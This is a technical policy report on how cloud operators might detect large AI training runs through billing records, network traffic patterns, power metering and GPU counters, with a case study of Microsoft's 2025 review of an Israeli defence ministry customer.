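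Cheaper chips can explain only a small part of this, since by Roodman and Bye's comparison the price of computing has fallen about six times more slowly. But price also reflects competition. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a given score, and suggest that AI companies can briefly charge a premium before rivals catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to separate these causes. It finds an overall fall of five- to tenfold a year and, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, attributes about threefold a year to better algorithms. On that estimate, an hour on the same chip produces about three times as much inference of a given quality as it did a year earlier, but the bill looks the same.

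Both studies measure the cost of using finished models, so their results don't justify also lowering a training threshold threefold a year. A model can be cheap to run because its developer spent more on training it. But training has also become more efficient, and Heim and colleagues recommend constantly re-evaluating the threshold for this reason. Heim and Egan supported the 10²⁶ figure in December 2023 because it excluded every existing model but would cover the next generation. As algorithms improve, developers will be able to match that generation with fewer operations, and some of their models will fall below the threshold.

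Heim and Egan also proposed that the Commerce Department collect figures every six months on how much computing US operators sell to each part of the world, including sales too small to trigger a report. Billing records are better suited to this than to judging a single run. If operators overestimate utilisation by 20% in both halves of the year, the growth rate between them will still be right. A general move to 8-bit training would distort the comparison, but gradually and across many customers.

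### Microsoft's review of an Israeli military customer

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit within Israel's defence ministry after a review of Microsoft's own business records. Microsoft says nobody looked at the customer's content during the review. The case is a rare public example of an operator using such records to decide whether a powerful customer had broken its rules. The dispute was about stored phone calls and ready-made AI services, so nobody needed to estimate the size of a training run.

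The press had already published some figures on the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's services. Transcend Media Service's *Leaked Documents Expose Deep Ties between Israeli Army and Microsoft*, a repost of an investigation by +972 Magazine, reported that the army's monthly consumption of AI services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, was 64 times higher in March 2024 than in the month before the war in Gaza. Translation made up about half of the average monthly AI consumption in the first year of the war, and OpenAI's GPT-4 about a quarter. An Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025), also based on internal company information, reported that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI's AI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its pre-war level. The reporters may have counted different services or used different baselines. The documents behind the lower figure did not specify how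 army units used the tools.

In May, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms of service or used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft and an outside firm had reviewed documents and interviewed dozens of employees. Microsoft added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

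On 6 August, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, made the much more specific allegation that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. It drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. The documents suggested that Microsoft was holding 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, which the reporters equated with about 200 million hours of audio. They acknowledged that they could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Their conversion implies about 58 megabytes per hour of audio, and the amount of data does not show whether the files contain phone calls, video or backups.

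Microsoft opened a second review on 15 August, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting". The evidence included the ministry's consumption of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. The reviewers had examined financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but not the ministry's content.

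Microsoft confirmed from the consumption records that the ministry was using storage in the country the reporters had named, as well as AI services. It could not tell from the records whether the files were phone calls or whose calls they were. That part of the allegation came from the reporters' sources, and Smith acknowledged that some of them had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. +972 Magazine quoted an intelligence source who said that Microsoft's local executives could easily have guessed the purpose, since the customer had told them it was running out of space for audio files. A Microsoft spokesperson said the company had not been aware of the surveillance. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's finding that the ministry was using its storage.

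Microsoft has not published the consumption figures or said how much the emails and internal documents contributed, so outsiders can't tell whether the usage records alone would have been enough. Microsoft seems to have needed a precise allegation before it could interpret what it had. Large purchases of storage and translation are unremarkable for a military customer at war, and the first review, which was based only on general concerns, found no breach.

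The customer also had time to react, since Microsoft disabled the services seven weeks after the August article was published. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, reported that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the article, and that intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to AWS. An operator that meters outgoing data could presumably notice thousands of terabytes leaving, though Microsoft has not said whether it noticed.

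Microsoft's final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, left the factual findings unchanged. It adds that Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) objected that the investigation never established what the military had stored or how it had used the data. Microsoft's five follow-up measures include stricter reviews before it signs national-security contracts and a new channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. None of the five involves closer monitoring of consumption data, so Microsoft seems to expect to learn of the next case from people rather than from usage records.

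## Recognising training from network traffic

The traffic between a customer's chips often shows whether they worked on one job or fifty. A bill shows how many chips the customer rented, but not how they were split between jobs. Machines that train a model together have to exchange data at every step, and the operator's switches can log each exchange in a network flow record. Each record gives the two endpoints of a transfer and its time, duration and size, but none of its contents. An operator can use these records to work out which chips worked together and when, without touching the customer's machines.

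### Why training leaves a pattern

Developers usually combine several ways of splitting a large training job among chips. In data parallelism, several copies of the model each process different examples. In each step, every copy calculates its own gradients, the numbers used to adjust the weights. The copies must average these gradients before updating the weights, which produces a large burst of traffic. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the group with the next layers. During the backward pass, data travel the same route in reverse. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic within a layer and combine their partial results several times per layer.

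The developer normally fixes this arrangement before the run starts, so each chip keeps exchanging data with the same few partners for thousands of steps. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 512-chip job in which each chip needs to reach only nine others over the network.

Training traffic is regular enough to calculate in advance. In *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied language models with 39 billion to 145 billion weights. They could work out which chips would exchange data, and how much, from a model's design and parallelism settings, without running the job. When they measured one chip's traffic during a training step, it alternated between bursts and pauses of consistent length.

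The simplest case is a job that uses only data parallelism and averages its gradients by the common "ring" method. Each chip then sends the following amount of data per step, where *d* is the number of copies of the model:

data sent = number of weights × bytes per number × 2(*d* − 1)/*d*

With 10 billion weights, two bytes per number and eight copies of the model, each chip sends 35 gigabytes per step. An operator could also use the formula in reverse to estimate a model's size from its traffic, which would help with compute accounting. In a large run, however, each chip holds only part of the model, so the operator would first have to work out how the developer had divided it.

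Most of the traffic never reaches a switch. Tensor parallelism produced more than 99% of the volume in Li and colleagues' measurements, and developers usually keep that traffic inside a machine, where much faster links connect the chips directly. In some of Nvidia's newer systems, such links connect 72 chips in a rack, which keeps even more traffic off the wider network. The operator has to rely on the small remainder, which comes mainly from pipeline and data parallelism.

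### Finding jobs in flow records

Huawei Cloud has used flow records this way since October 2024. Its LLMPrism system, developed with Jiang and colleagues (2025), diagnoses slow training jobs that the operator cannot look inside.

LLMPrism first groups together chips that exchange data. This can split one job into several groups because of how data centers wire their machines. As Liu and colleagues explain, one set of switches typically connects the first chip in every machine, another set connects the second chips, and so on. Communication software keeps traffic between machines on these routes, so a job on eight-chip machines can look like eight separate jobs. LLMPrism then uses the layout of the machines to merge the groups. In one test on 2,880 chips, it found 19 jobs from one minute of records.

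LLMPrism finds the boundaries between training steps from the gaps between transfers, and uses transfer sizes to distinguish pipeline parallelism from data parallelism. Pipeline stages tend to pass on blocks of the same size, while the gradient averaging in data parallelism usually involves blocks of several sizes. In five jobs of 1,024 chips each, LLMPrism identified the type of parallelism with 100% accuracy, which fell to 96% without a step that corrects its first labels. Its reconstructed timelines were accurate to within 0.3%.

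These results address two weaknesses of billing records. If the traffic shows that a customer's 40,000 chips are running dozens of unconnected jobs, a regulator looking for a single run of 10²⁶ operations can probably rule that customer out. The timeline also shows when a job has stalled, so the operator doesn't have to count idle hours as computing.

Alibaba Cloud's SkeletonHunter, in use since March 2024, recovers similar information from less detailed data. It finds network faults by testing the connections between chips that communicate, which requires identifying those chips first. Liu and colleagues could not see how customers had divided their models, so they used the volume of traffic at each network card, second by second. Cards in the same position in different copies of a model have bursts of traffic at the same times. SkeletonHunter separates each card's traffic into frequencies,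 much as audio software separates a sound into pitches, and groups the cards with similar results. Small delays between the bursts then show the order of the pipeline stages. The system covers more than 40,000 chips and about 2,000 jobs at a time.

Liu and colleagues report that 98.2% of the faults SkeletonHunter flagged were real and that it found 99.3% of all real faults. These figures measure fault detection, so they cannot serve as accuracy rates for workload classification. The researchers also warn that SkeletonHunter may identify the arrangement incorrectly when a customer is only debugging software or uses a new kind of parallelism.

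Many operators would need more detailed records than they collect by default. Liu and colleagues put a typical training round at about 30 seconds, so AWS's standard five-minute network readings would average about ten rounds together. Even one-second readings flatten the bursts. The peaks in SkeletonHunter's data reach about 15 gigabits per second, but the true peaks were close to the network cards' maximum speed, which is 200 or 400 gigabits per second in the cluster the researchers evaluated.

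Flow records, like billing data, are weaker evidence for an outside verifier because the operator keeps them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that workload classification could use measurements from switches as well as chips, with secure hardware to show that the reports came from the monitored equipment.

### Why this does not yet separate training from inference

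Neither system had to tell training from inference, as a regulator would, because the researchers already knew that the jobs were training. LLMPrism's test jobs belonged to internal customers, and its grouping step treats the jobs it finds as training. SkeletonHunter runs on a service where customers submit training jobs.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues listed high bandwidth between servers as a requirement of large training workloads and suggested using it to classify them. Large-scale inference now often runs across several machines and needs high bandwidth between them too, mainly because developers have changed how they serve models.

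To answer a request, chips first process the whole prompt (prefill), then produce the reply one token at a time (decode). Running the two phases on separate groups of machines has become the industry standard, according to *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026). *ARK* (2026) gives the example of the system behind Kimi, the chatbot of the Chinese company Moonshot AI. For each request, the prefill machine must send the decode machine its stored intermediate results, known as the KV cache. Each transfer is about 256 megabytes in an example from *Not All Prefills Are Equal*.

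*An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) analyses a week of records from one application at Alibaba. In the median hour, the average KV cache transfer took 1.10 times as long as the prefill computation. IETF's *AI Inference Fabric Benchmarking* (2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body and not an agreed standard, describes clusters in which thousands of simultaneous requests create sustained traffic of several terabytes per second. An operator that treated heavy traffic between machines as a sign of training would wrongly flag services like these.

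The pattern of traffic is a more promising sign of training than its volume. Deployed inference systems choose a decode machine by how busy it is, so a prefill machine's partners change from one request to the next, while a chip in a training job keeps the same ones. The cache also travels only from prefill to decode, whereas chips averaging their gradients both send and receive. Timing should help too. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) reports that the number and mix of requests fluctuate continuously in production, which should make inference traffic much less regular than training traffic.

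Some inference looks more like training. According to *RAPID-LLM* (2025), inference largely reuses the communication patterns of the forward pass. This matters most for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Developers spread the experts across machines, so the chips exchange data before and after each layer of experts in both training and inference.

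Message size helps somewhat in distinguishing training from inference. With tensor parallelism, the data for a single token is only about 8 to 16 kibibytes per exchange for some common model sizes, according to *Towards Training Private LLMs* (2026), though this traffic often stays inside a machine. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), which covers Meta's clusters, puts an exchange between experts during inference at a few megabytes. It describes inference messages as small to medium and training flows as medium to large. The two ranges overlap at medium sizes, and an inference service sends larger messages when it handles many requests together.

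The backward pass may be a better sign of training. Li and colleagues found that during training each layer of experts produces four exchanges per batch of data, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. The backward exchanges repeat the forward ones because the calculation has to return each token to the experts that processed it. Inference produces only the two forward exchanges. Pipeline parallelism should leave a similar trace, since training sends large blocks of data back through the stages and inference does not. Li and colleagues used the repetition to predict traffic and did not try to classify workloads with it. Ordinary flow records may also be too coarse to show the repetition, because a chip can process a layer in milliseconds.

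Efficient training can also blur the pattern. Developers often overlap the averaging of gradients with computation so that chips don't sit idle, as Si and colleagues describe. The data still cross the network, but the overlap presumably spreads out the burst and shortens the gaps that LLMPrism uses to find the steps.

A fair test would mix training jobs with inference spread over many machines and count how many of each the operator mislabelled. The test would need repeating because Heim and colleagues warned that traffic patterns would change with algorithms and hardware. A good example is running prefill and decode on separate machines, which was standard practice by March 2026, though the main research papers on it date only from 2024.

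### Traffic from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning mixes training and inference, so it produces both kinds of traffic. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes two common arrangements. Either the same chips alternate between inference and training, or each task has its own chips and the two run at the same time.

When training and inference run on separate chips, the training chips exchange gradients among themselves and regularly send updated weights to the inference chips. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) treats these as two separate channels. The weight updates could be useful to an observer because an ordinary chatbot service receives new weights only when it installs a new model or adds machines. *RollArt* (2025) identifies these updates as the main source of communication overhead between the training and inference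 stages. For a model with 70 billion weights stored as two-byte numbers, a full update is 140 gigabytes. Repeated transfers of that size into a supposed inference cluster would strongly suggest that it was taking part in training.

This evidence may not last, because large updates slow the job down, which gives developers a reason to shrink them. *SparseRL-Sync* cut the data transferred by a factor of 32 to 54, and by up to about 100 with compression, without changing the training results. A hundredfold cut would reduce the 140 gigabytes to 1.4, roughly the size of five or six of the 256-megabyte cache transfers that ordinary inference produces. Adopting more efficient software could therefore remove most of this signature from a customer's traffic.

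An operator could also miss the updates by monitoring the wrong network. AI clusters usually have a fast "backend" network between the chips and a slower "frontend" network for other traffic. *RLBoost* (2025) points out that on public clouds, weights sent from a training cluster to separate inference machines may have to use the frontend, even within one data center. *OrchestrRL* (Tan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the traffic of reinforcement learning with separate stages as diverse and changing, so a classifier built around the regular pattern of ordinary training might not recognise it.

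### Traffic to and from the internet

The frontend network also typically carries training data, saved copies of the model, and traffic to and from the outside world. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to communicate little with the internet while it was under way. A public chatbot must receive requests and send replies all day, usually with more traffic when its users are awake. *ServeGen* (2025) reports that a single model with 310 billion weights at one large cloud provider received 240 million requests in a month, an average of about 93 per second.

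The number and timing of connections are more informative than the volume, because text takes up little space. If each of those requests and its reply came to 10 kilobytes, the month's traffic would total 2.4 terabytes. The 15.6 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 405B would occupy around 60 terabytes as plain text, assuming four bytes per token. A developer that copied such a dataset into the cluster over the internet would generate far more outside traffic than the chatbot, but in a few large transfers rather than millions of small exchanges.

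Steady user traffic is good evidence that a customer is running a model, but the customer may be training another one on the rest of its chips. To tell which chips serve the users, the operator has to follow the requests through the cluster. Requests usually go first to ordinary servers, which check users' accounts and pass the requests on. If those servers are in another company's cloud, the operator may see only a few busy connections and no sign of individual users.

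Such records can also reveal private information. Encryption hides the text of a message but leaves its approximate size visible. *Introducing Large Language Models as the Next Challenging Internet Traffic Source* (2025) recorded the bytes exchanged with online models for 1,000 questions per model. Other researchers have inferred the topics of conversations from encrypted traffic. To classify workloads, an operator could presumably keep hourly counts of connections and discard the individual records.

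A lack of user traffic is much weaker evidence of training. *Shift Parallelism* (2025) distinguishes interactive requests, which arrive one or a few at a time, from batch requests, which arrive in thousands or millions at once. A company might submit a batch to classify all the text in a database, and the chips could then work for hours with almost no outside communication. AI developers also run their own models at scale to test them or to generate training data. To distinguish these workloads from training, the operator would have to look for signs of a backward pass in the traffic between the chips.

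## What electricity use shows about computing

An AI chip draws much more power when it is calculating than when it is waiting for data. In a large training run, thousands of chips switch between the two at nearly the same time, so an operator can look for signs of training in its electricity readings as well as in its network traffic. Operators already need meters to avoid overloading their wiring. What they can learn about a workload depends on where each meter is and how often it takes a reading.

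### Meters on buildings, racks, machines and chips

Electricity reaches the chips through a series of switchboards and panels. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta site with about 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Each of its five buildings has 12 main switchboards, rated at around 3 megawatts each. These feed smaller panels that each supply up to 197.5 kilowatts, enough for roughly four racks (the cabinets that hold the machines).

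| Meter | What it covers | How often it reads | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building or switchboard | A thousand chips or more, with networking and cooling | Up to every 3 seconds at Meta | Mixes many jobs together |
| Power panel | A few racks | Up to every 3 seconds at Meta | May mix several jobs |
| Rack power supply | 36 chips at Meta | One-second averages, logged every few seconds | Reads too high |
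| Machine | Its processors and AI chips | About every 0.1 seconds | Relies on software inside the machine |
| Chip's own sensor | One chip | About every 0.1 seconds | Error of about 5% |
| Added probe | One chip's power cable | Up to millions of times a second | Someone has to fit one to each chip |

Meta's engineers correct the rack readings by taking the 70th percentile of each minute's values, which closely matches readings from the more accurate panel sensors. This works well for managing power, but a single figure per minute cannot show changes within that minute.

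Smaller operators often have less detailed data. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, note that companies leasing out data-center space often have little information about power use by rack or machine. Readings from their meters further upstream are harder to interpret because they also include equipment such as cooling. At the Meta site, cooling needs more power in summer, so a switchboard's reading can rise while the chips do the same work.

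Power data is better evidence of what kind of computing a chip is doing than of how much. Training and inference make a chip's power rise and fall in different patterns, and an observer can recognise a pattern even if the meter reads 5% too high. To estimate the amount of computing, the observer has to convert energy into operations, and the energy each operation uses depends on details that a power meter does not record.

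### Recognising training from one chip's current

The most detailed test of the pattern comes from *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models with 4 billion to 21 billion weights and 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting numbers, copying memory or leaving the chip idle.

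Each model ran inference and three kinds of training. One adjusted all the weights, another adjusted only a small added set (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA), and the third processed several batches before each weight update. The classifier first separated recordings of AI work from other recordings, then separated training from inference. It used 30 features of the signal, such as the share of its strength at different frequencies, and did not use the absolute size of the current.

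The classifier was right 97% of the time on models that Gargiulo and Kulp had left out when fitting it, compared with 55% for labelling every recording as training. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in current during the weight update, a stage that inference doesn't have. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit this stage, since the chip has to read and rewrite many numbers while doing little arithmetic on them.

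Accuracy was still about 95% at a reduced sampling rate of 38,000 readings a second. But that is nearly 4,000 times faster than a chip's own power sensor can reliably take readings, so the result doesn't show that ordinary telemetry would work as well.

The recordings also differ from large-scale AI work in ways that could matter. Every training recording contained at least one complete weight update, which was possible because these models needed only about a second per step. At the 30 seconds per step that Liu and colleagues report for large clusters, most five-second recordings would contain no update at all. The inference recordings covered only prefill and not the generation of replies, which loads the chip differently. (Gargiulo and Kulp also tested disguised training, with less consistent results.)

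A later study suggests that the classifier's accuracy may not carry over to new recordings. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested two published versions of the classifier on new data from an H200. The version fitted only to ordinary workloads mislabelled 2.4% of prefill (prompt-processing) recordings as training. The version also fitted to disguised workloads mislabelled all the prefill recordings as training, which would have led an operator to accuse honest customers.

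Kimpson's alternative does not need examples of training. The observer records the work a customer has declared, in this case prefill, token generation and idling, and then flags anything that looks different. The system flagged every five-second window of ordinary training in the development recordings. On a separate test day it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, although the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time.

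The drawback is that any undeclared work can set off the alarm, even if it has nothing to do with AI. When Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI programs, the system was in alarm 99.8% of the time. It also flagged all prefill when the reference recordings left prefill out, and with a short reference recording from one day, it flagged 29% of token generation on other days. This approach might suit a treaty under which a site declares a few fixed workloads, but a cloud operator whose customers change their programs every day would get constant alarms. Kimpson tested only one small model, with 168 million weights, on one chip.

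### Power swings in large training runs

The largest training runs can be detected without a special probe. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports power readings from a large training job on H100 racks. The chips draw close to their maximum rated power while they calculate, but their power can fall almost to idle when they stop to combine their results. Because the chips do this together, the swings add up to tens or hundreds of megawatts in the largest jobs.

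*EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a job on 50,000 chips, which might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating. Power varies much less on a chip working alone, because it doesn't have to wait for others. In one measurement on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, the training cycle changed the power by only about 0.4%. The swing can therefore be easier to detect at the building's meter than on one chip, as long as a single job uses most of the building.

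Inference should draw steadier power than training, because servers answering separate requests don't all reach their peaks at once. Vercellino and colleagues summarise measurements from Microsoft's cloud in which training left about 3% of the power capacity unused at its peaks, compared with about 21% for inference. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) suggests that inference may spread over smaller synchronised groups of servers and so cause smaller power swings, but it notes a lack of real-world data.

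Some training runs also draw steady power, so a steady reading does not prove that the chips are running inference. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) recorded consistent chip power during training, except for sharp drops when the system saved a copy of the model. The power could have stayed consistent because the chips exchanged data while they computed.

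### Finding the rhythm at a building's meter

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether metering a whole facility's power would be enough to detect AI training. They had no real facility data, so they simulated a site where one job used 90% of the power that went to AI work. That job was training in half of the simulations and inference in the other half, and both halves had the same kinds of smaller training jobs in the background.

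The method divides the readings into 16-second frames and calculates how strongly the power varies at each frequency. It then looks for a strong frequency that changes only gradually from one frame to the next. It allows for gradual change because a single overheated chip can slow every step of a job. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with a false-positive rate of 1%, which would produce about three false alarms a day at each meter. A further test, which combined the evidence from a whole day, raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days when the main job was inference.

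Kimpson and colleagues found that the meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32%, because averaging hides a training cycle that lasts about a second. Meta's readings would not meet this specification, since its rack readings are one-second averages and its panel readings come every three seconds at best. Adding a suitable meter to a building would be much easier than fitting a probe to every chip.

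But the assumption about speed may not hold for the largest jobs. The simulated training runs repeat every 0.7 to 2 seconds, while Choukse and colleagues report that real power swings occur anywhere from about once a second to once every tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. In a trace that Jensen and colleagues based on Choukse's data, the biggest dips come about 22 seconds apart. The detector doesn't search for rhythms that slow, although it could with longer frames. Readings every three seconds might be frequent enough to pick up these slower swings, so some existing meters could be more useful than the simulation implies.

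The simulation also depends on its models of power use. The model for training comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), which used published measurements to set values such as the share of each cycle that chips spend computing (55% to 80%). Kimpson and colleagues had to write their own model for inference and did not check it against measurements. They warn that other regular loads could trigger the detector, such as machines that do only prefill, or inference jobs that process large batches of text. Both are common, so an operator would need to measure the false-positive rate on its own customers' inference before acting on an alarm.

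### Whether smoothing removes the signal

Operators have their own reasons to remove these swings. According to Nvidia, power plants can take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, and repeated swings can damage equipment. Choukse and colleagues compare three remedies, which differ in how much of the training pattern a meter can still record.

The first way to remove training pulses from power readings is to give the chips extra calculations during the pauses. Ardestani and colleagues describe a program that does this at Meta, drawing up to about 800 watts per chip and slowing training by less than 3%. It removed the pulses from the power readings of a region-scale cluster. Because the chips use the extra power themselves, a meter placed closer to them would not show the pulses either. A fast probe might still distinguish the extra calculations from a weight update, but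 Gargiulo and Kulp did not test this.

Nvidia's GB200 has a similar built-in feature that sets a minimum power level for each chip and limits how quickly its power can change. The minimum can be set no higher than 90% of the chip's rated power, and short peaks can reach at least 110%, so the chip's power can still vary by 20% of its rating. A 100-megawatt job could therefore swing by 20 megawatts, which a building's meter could easily register.

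When a battery smooths a data center's draw from the grid, a meter between the battery and the machines would still record the full swings in power. Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype that stores energy when a rack's power falls and releases it when the power rises. The rack's draw can still drop by 80% in milliseconds, while the draw from the grid changes over tens of seconds. Kimpson and colleagues add that the battery would charge and discharge in the same rhythm as the machines' power, so an observer could also meter the battery.

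Smoothing is less likely to mislead an operator than an outside verifier. Choukse and colleagues point out that on rented chips, the software method requires close cooperation between the customer and the cloud company, so an operator that has helped a customer smooth a large training job already knows about the job.

### Why the same energy can mean different amounts of computing

At any moment, a chip's power is roughly:

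power = energy per operation × operations per second + idle power

An observer can't find the number of operations just by subtracting the idle power and dividing by the energy per operation, because that energy varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how much it varies on Nvidia's A100. Changing the number format altered it by a factor of 13.5, since arithmetic on longer numbers uses more circuitry. Changing the values of the numbers altered it by a factor of almost two, because a circuit uses energy when its inputs change, so multiplying zeros uses little.

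Across all the tests, each operation used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A kilowatt-hour used for arithmetic could therefore power between 1.8 × 10¹⁷ and 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, a 25-fold range.

An observer who knows that the work used 16-bit numbers can narrow the range to 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. The upper figure is still about twice the lower, as in the 25% to 50% range of utilisation that a cautious operator might assume when working from a bill. The extremes come from artificial data, so real training probably varies less.

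Ordinary management decisions also change how much computing a unit of electricity supports. Ardestani and colleagues projected that lowering a GB200's power limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would reduce its performance by only 5%, which means about 14% more work per unit of energy. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, smoothing power draw by keeping chips at 90% of their rated power raised energy use by 10.5% without any additional training.

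Power readings are more helpful for telling whether the chips were working at all. An idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts in these tests, while a fully loaded one draws about 370. An operator could use this difference to exclude idle hours from its estimate of the most computing the chips could have done.

### How much computing a reading leaves uncertain

Kimpson and colleagues turned these ranges into a bound on undetected computing. They assume that the meter is trustworthy and that the declared work really ran. The bound is the largest amount of additional computing that would still be consistent with the meter's reading, as a share of the most the chip could have done in the declared number format:

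β(*h*) = min[*s* *h* + *b*, (1 − *h*) *g*]

- *h* is the declared utilisation, or the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work used.
- *s* is the uncertainty in the energy per operation. For 16-bit work the range is 1.09 picojoules wide. Dividing by 0.51, the lowest measured cost of an additional operation, gives 2.14.
- *b* is the uncertainty in idle power. The measured range, widened to allow for meter error, is about 41 watts, enough energy for additional computing equal to 0.26 of capacity.
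- *g* is the speed ratio of the number formats. The A100 can do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, so *g* is 2.

The first expression is the limit set by energy. It grows with *h* because the uncertainty about each declared operation adds up. The second is the limit set by the chip's remaining capacity, which shrinks as the declared work increases. The additional computing has to satisfy both limits, so the bound is the smaller one.

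| Declared utilisation | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 34% | 0.99 | 1.32 | 0.99 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The upper bound on undeclared work is highest when declared work uses 42% of the chip's 16-bit capacity, where it reaches 1.16 times that capacity. The chip's total work could then be anywhere from 0.42 to 1.58 times its 16-bit capacity, and the energy reading alone could not be used to narrow that range. The total can exceed 1 because 8-bit operations are faster. At 34%, a typical utilisation for large training runs, the bound is nearly as high, at 0.99.

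These figures probably overstate the uncertainty. They combine the most unfavourable value of every quantity, and a real workload may not reach all of those values at once. They also assume that the chip can run at its published peak speed. Using the speeds that Kimpson and colleagues measured lowers the worst case to 0.91. To find out how much of the uncertainty is real, the researchers constructed pairs of runs that used the same total energy, and the runs in one pair differed by 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. Even the lower figure leaves a large uncertainty in any estimate based on energy alone.

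### What it takes to narrow the range

With more information, Kimpson and colleagues can reduce the bound to 0.059, or about 6% of capacity. The largest reduction, to 0.34, comes from rerunning the declared work on the verifier's own hardware and measuring the energy it uses. This requires the two sets of hardware to match closely and the verifier to know the original chip's clock speed. Without the clock speed, the bound stays at about 1, and they say no method of establishing that speed is ready for use.

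The rest of the reduction depends on assumptions about the work. If any undeclared computing used at least as much energy per operation as the two measured AI workloads, the bound falls to 0.071. If the chip was also already warmed up and loaded with data, the bound falls to 0.059. Both assumptions are plausible for AI work, but a meter cannot confirm them.

Rerunning the work also requires the customer's code and data, so an operator could not reach even the 0.34 figure without the customer's cooperation.

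All of these numbers come from the energy counters built into A100 chips rather than from external meters. Three further A100s gave results within 2% to 3% of each other, but newer chips could differ more. A meter on the supply cable would also include losses in power conversion and some of the cooling, which would widen the uncertainty. Kimpson and colleagues have not extended the bound to many chips sharing one meter, where the result would also depend on how the operator divided the declared work among the chips.

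## Classifying workloads from the counters on AI chips

A power meter gives an operator one measurement of a chip's activity. The chip's counters provide others, such as memory use and clock speed. A classifier that also uses these readings can usually tell training from inference on machines with up to eight chips. But on a large cloud, even a low error rate could produce more false alarms than correct ones.

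### What the chip reports

The NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) provides readings on the state of Nvidia's chips. Rahman and Tajdari built their classifier on nine of these readings, taken once a second.

| Reading | What it measures | What it can suggest |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | Share of time that the chip was running any program | Whether the chip is busy, idle or switching between the two |
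| Memory utilisation | Share of time that the chip was reading or writing its main memory | Whether the work depends heavily on memory |
| Memory used | Megabytes occupied | Size of the model and of the working data stored with it |
| Power draw | Watts | How hard the circuits are working |
| Temperature | Degrees Celsius | How heavy the load has been over the past few minutes |
| Clock speeds (two readings) | Speed of the processing units and of the memory | Whether the chip has slowed down to save power or stay cool |
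| PCIe traffic (two readings) | Data sent to and received from the rest of the machine | Loading of new data or saving of results |

Every Nvidia GPU since the 2016 Pascal generation provides these readings, and collecting them doesn't measurably slow the customer's work. An operator can get most of them from nvidia-smi, a command-line tool built on the same library. The tool can repeat a query automatically. According to Nvidia, it does so every five seconds by default, but users can choose a shorter interval.

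Nvidia's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines the two utilization figures over a sample period of between a sixth of a second and one second. Because they measure time rather than arithmetic, they are of little use for compute accounting. The activity of the chip's tensor cores, the units that multiply grids of numbers, would be a better guide. Nvidia's separate data-center monitoring tool, DCGM, reports this activity and the traffic on direct links between chips. Rahman and Tajdari left out both measurements to test how much an observer could learn from a minimal set of counters.

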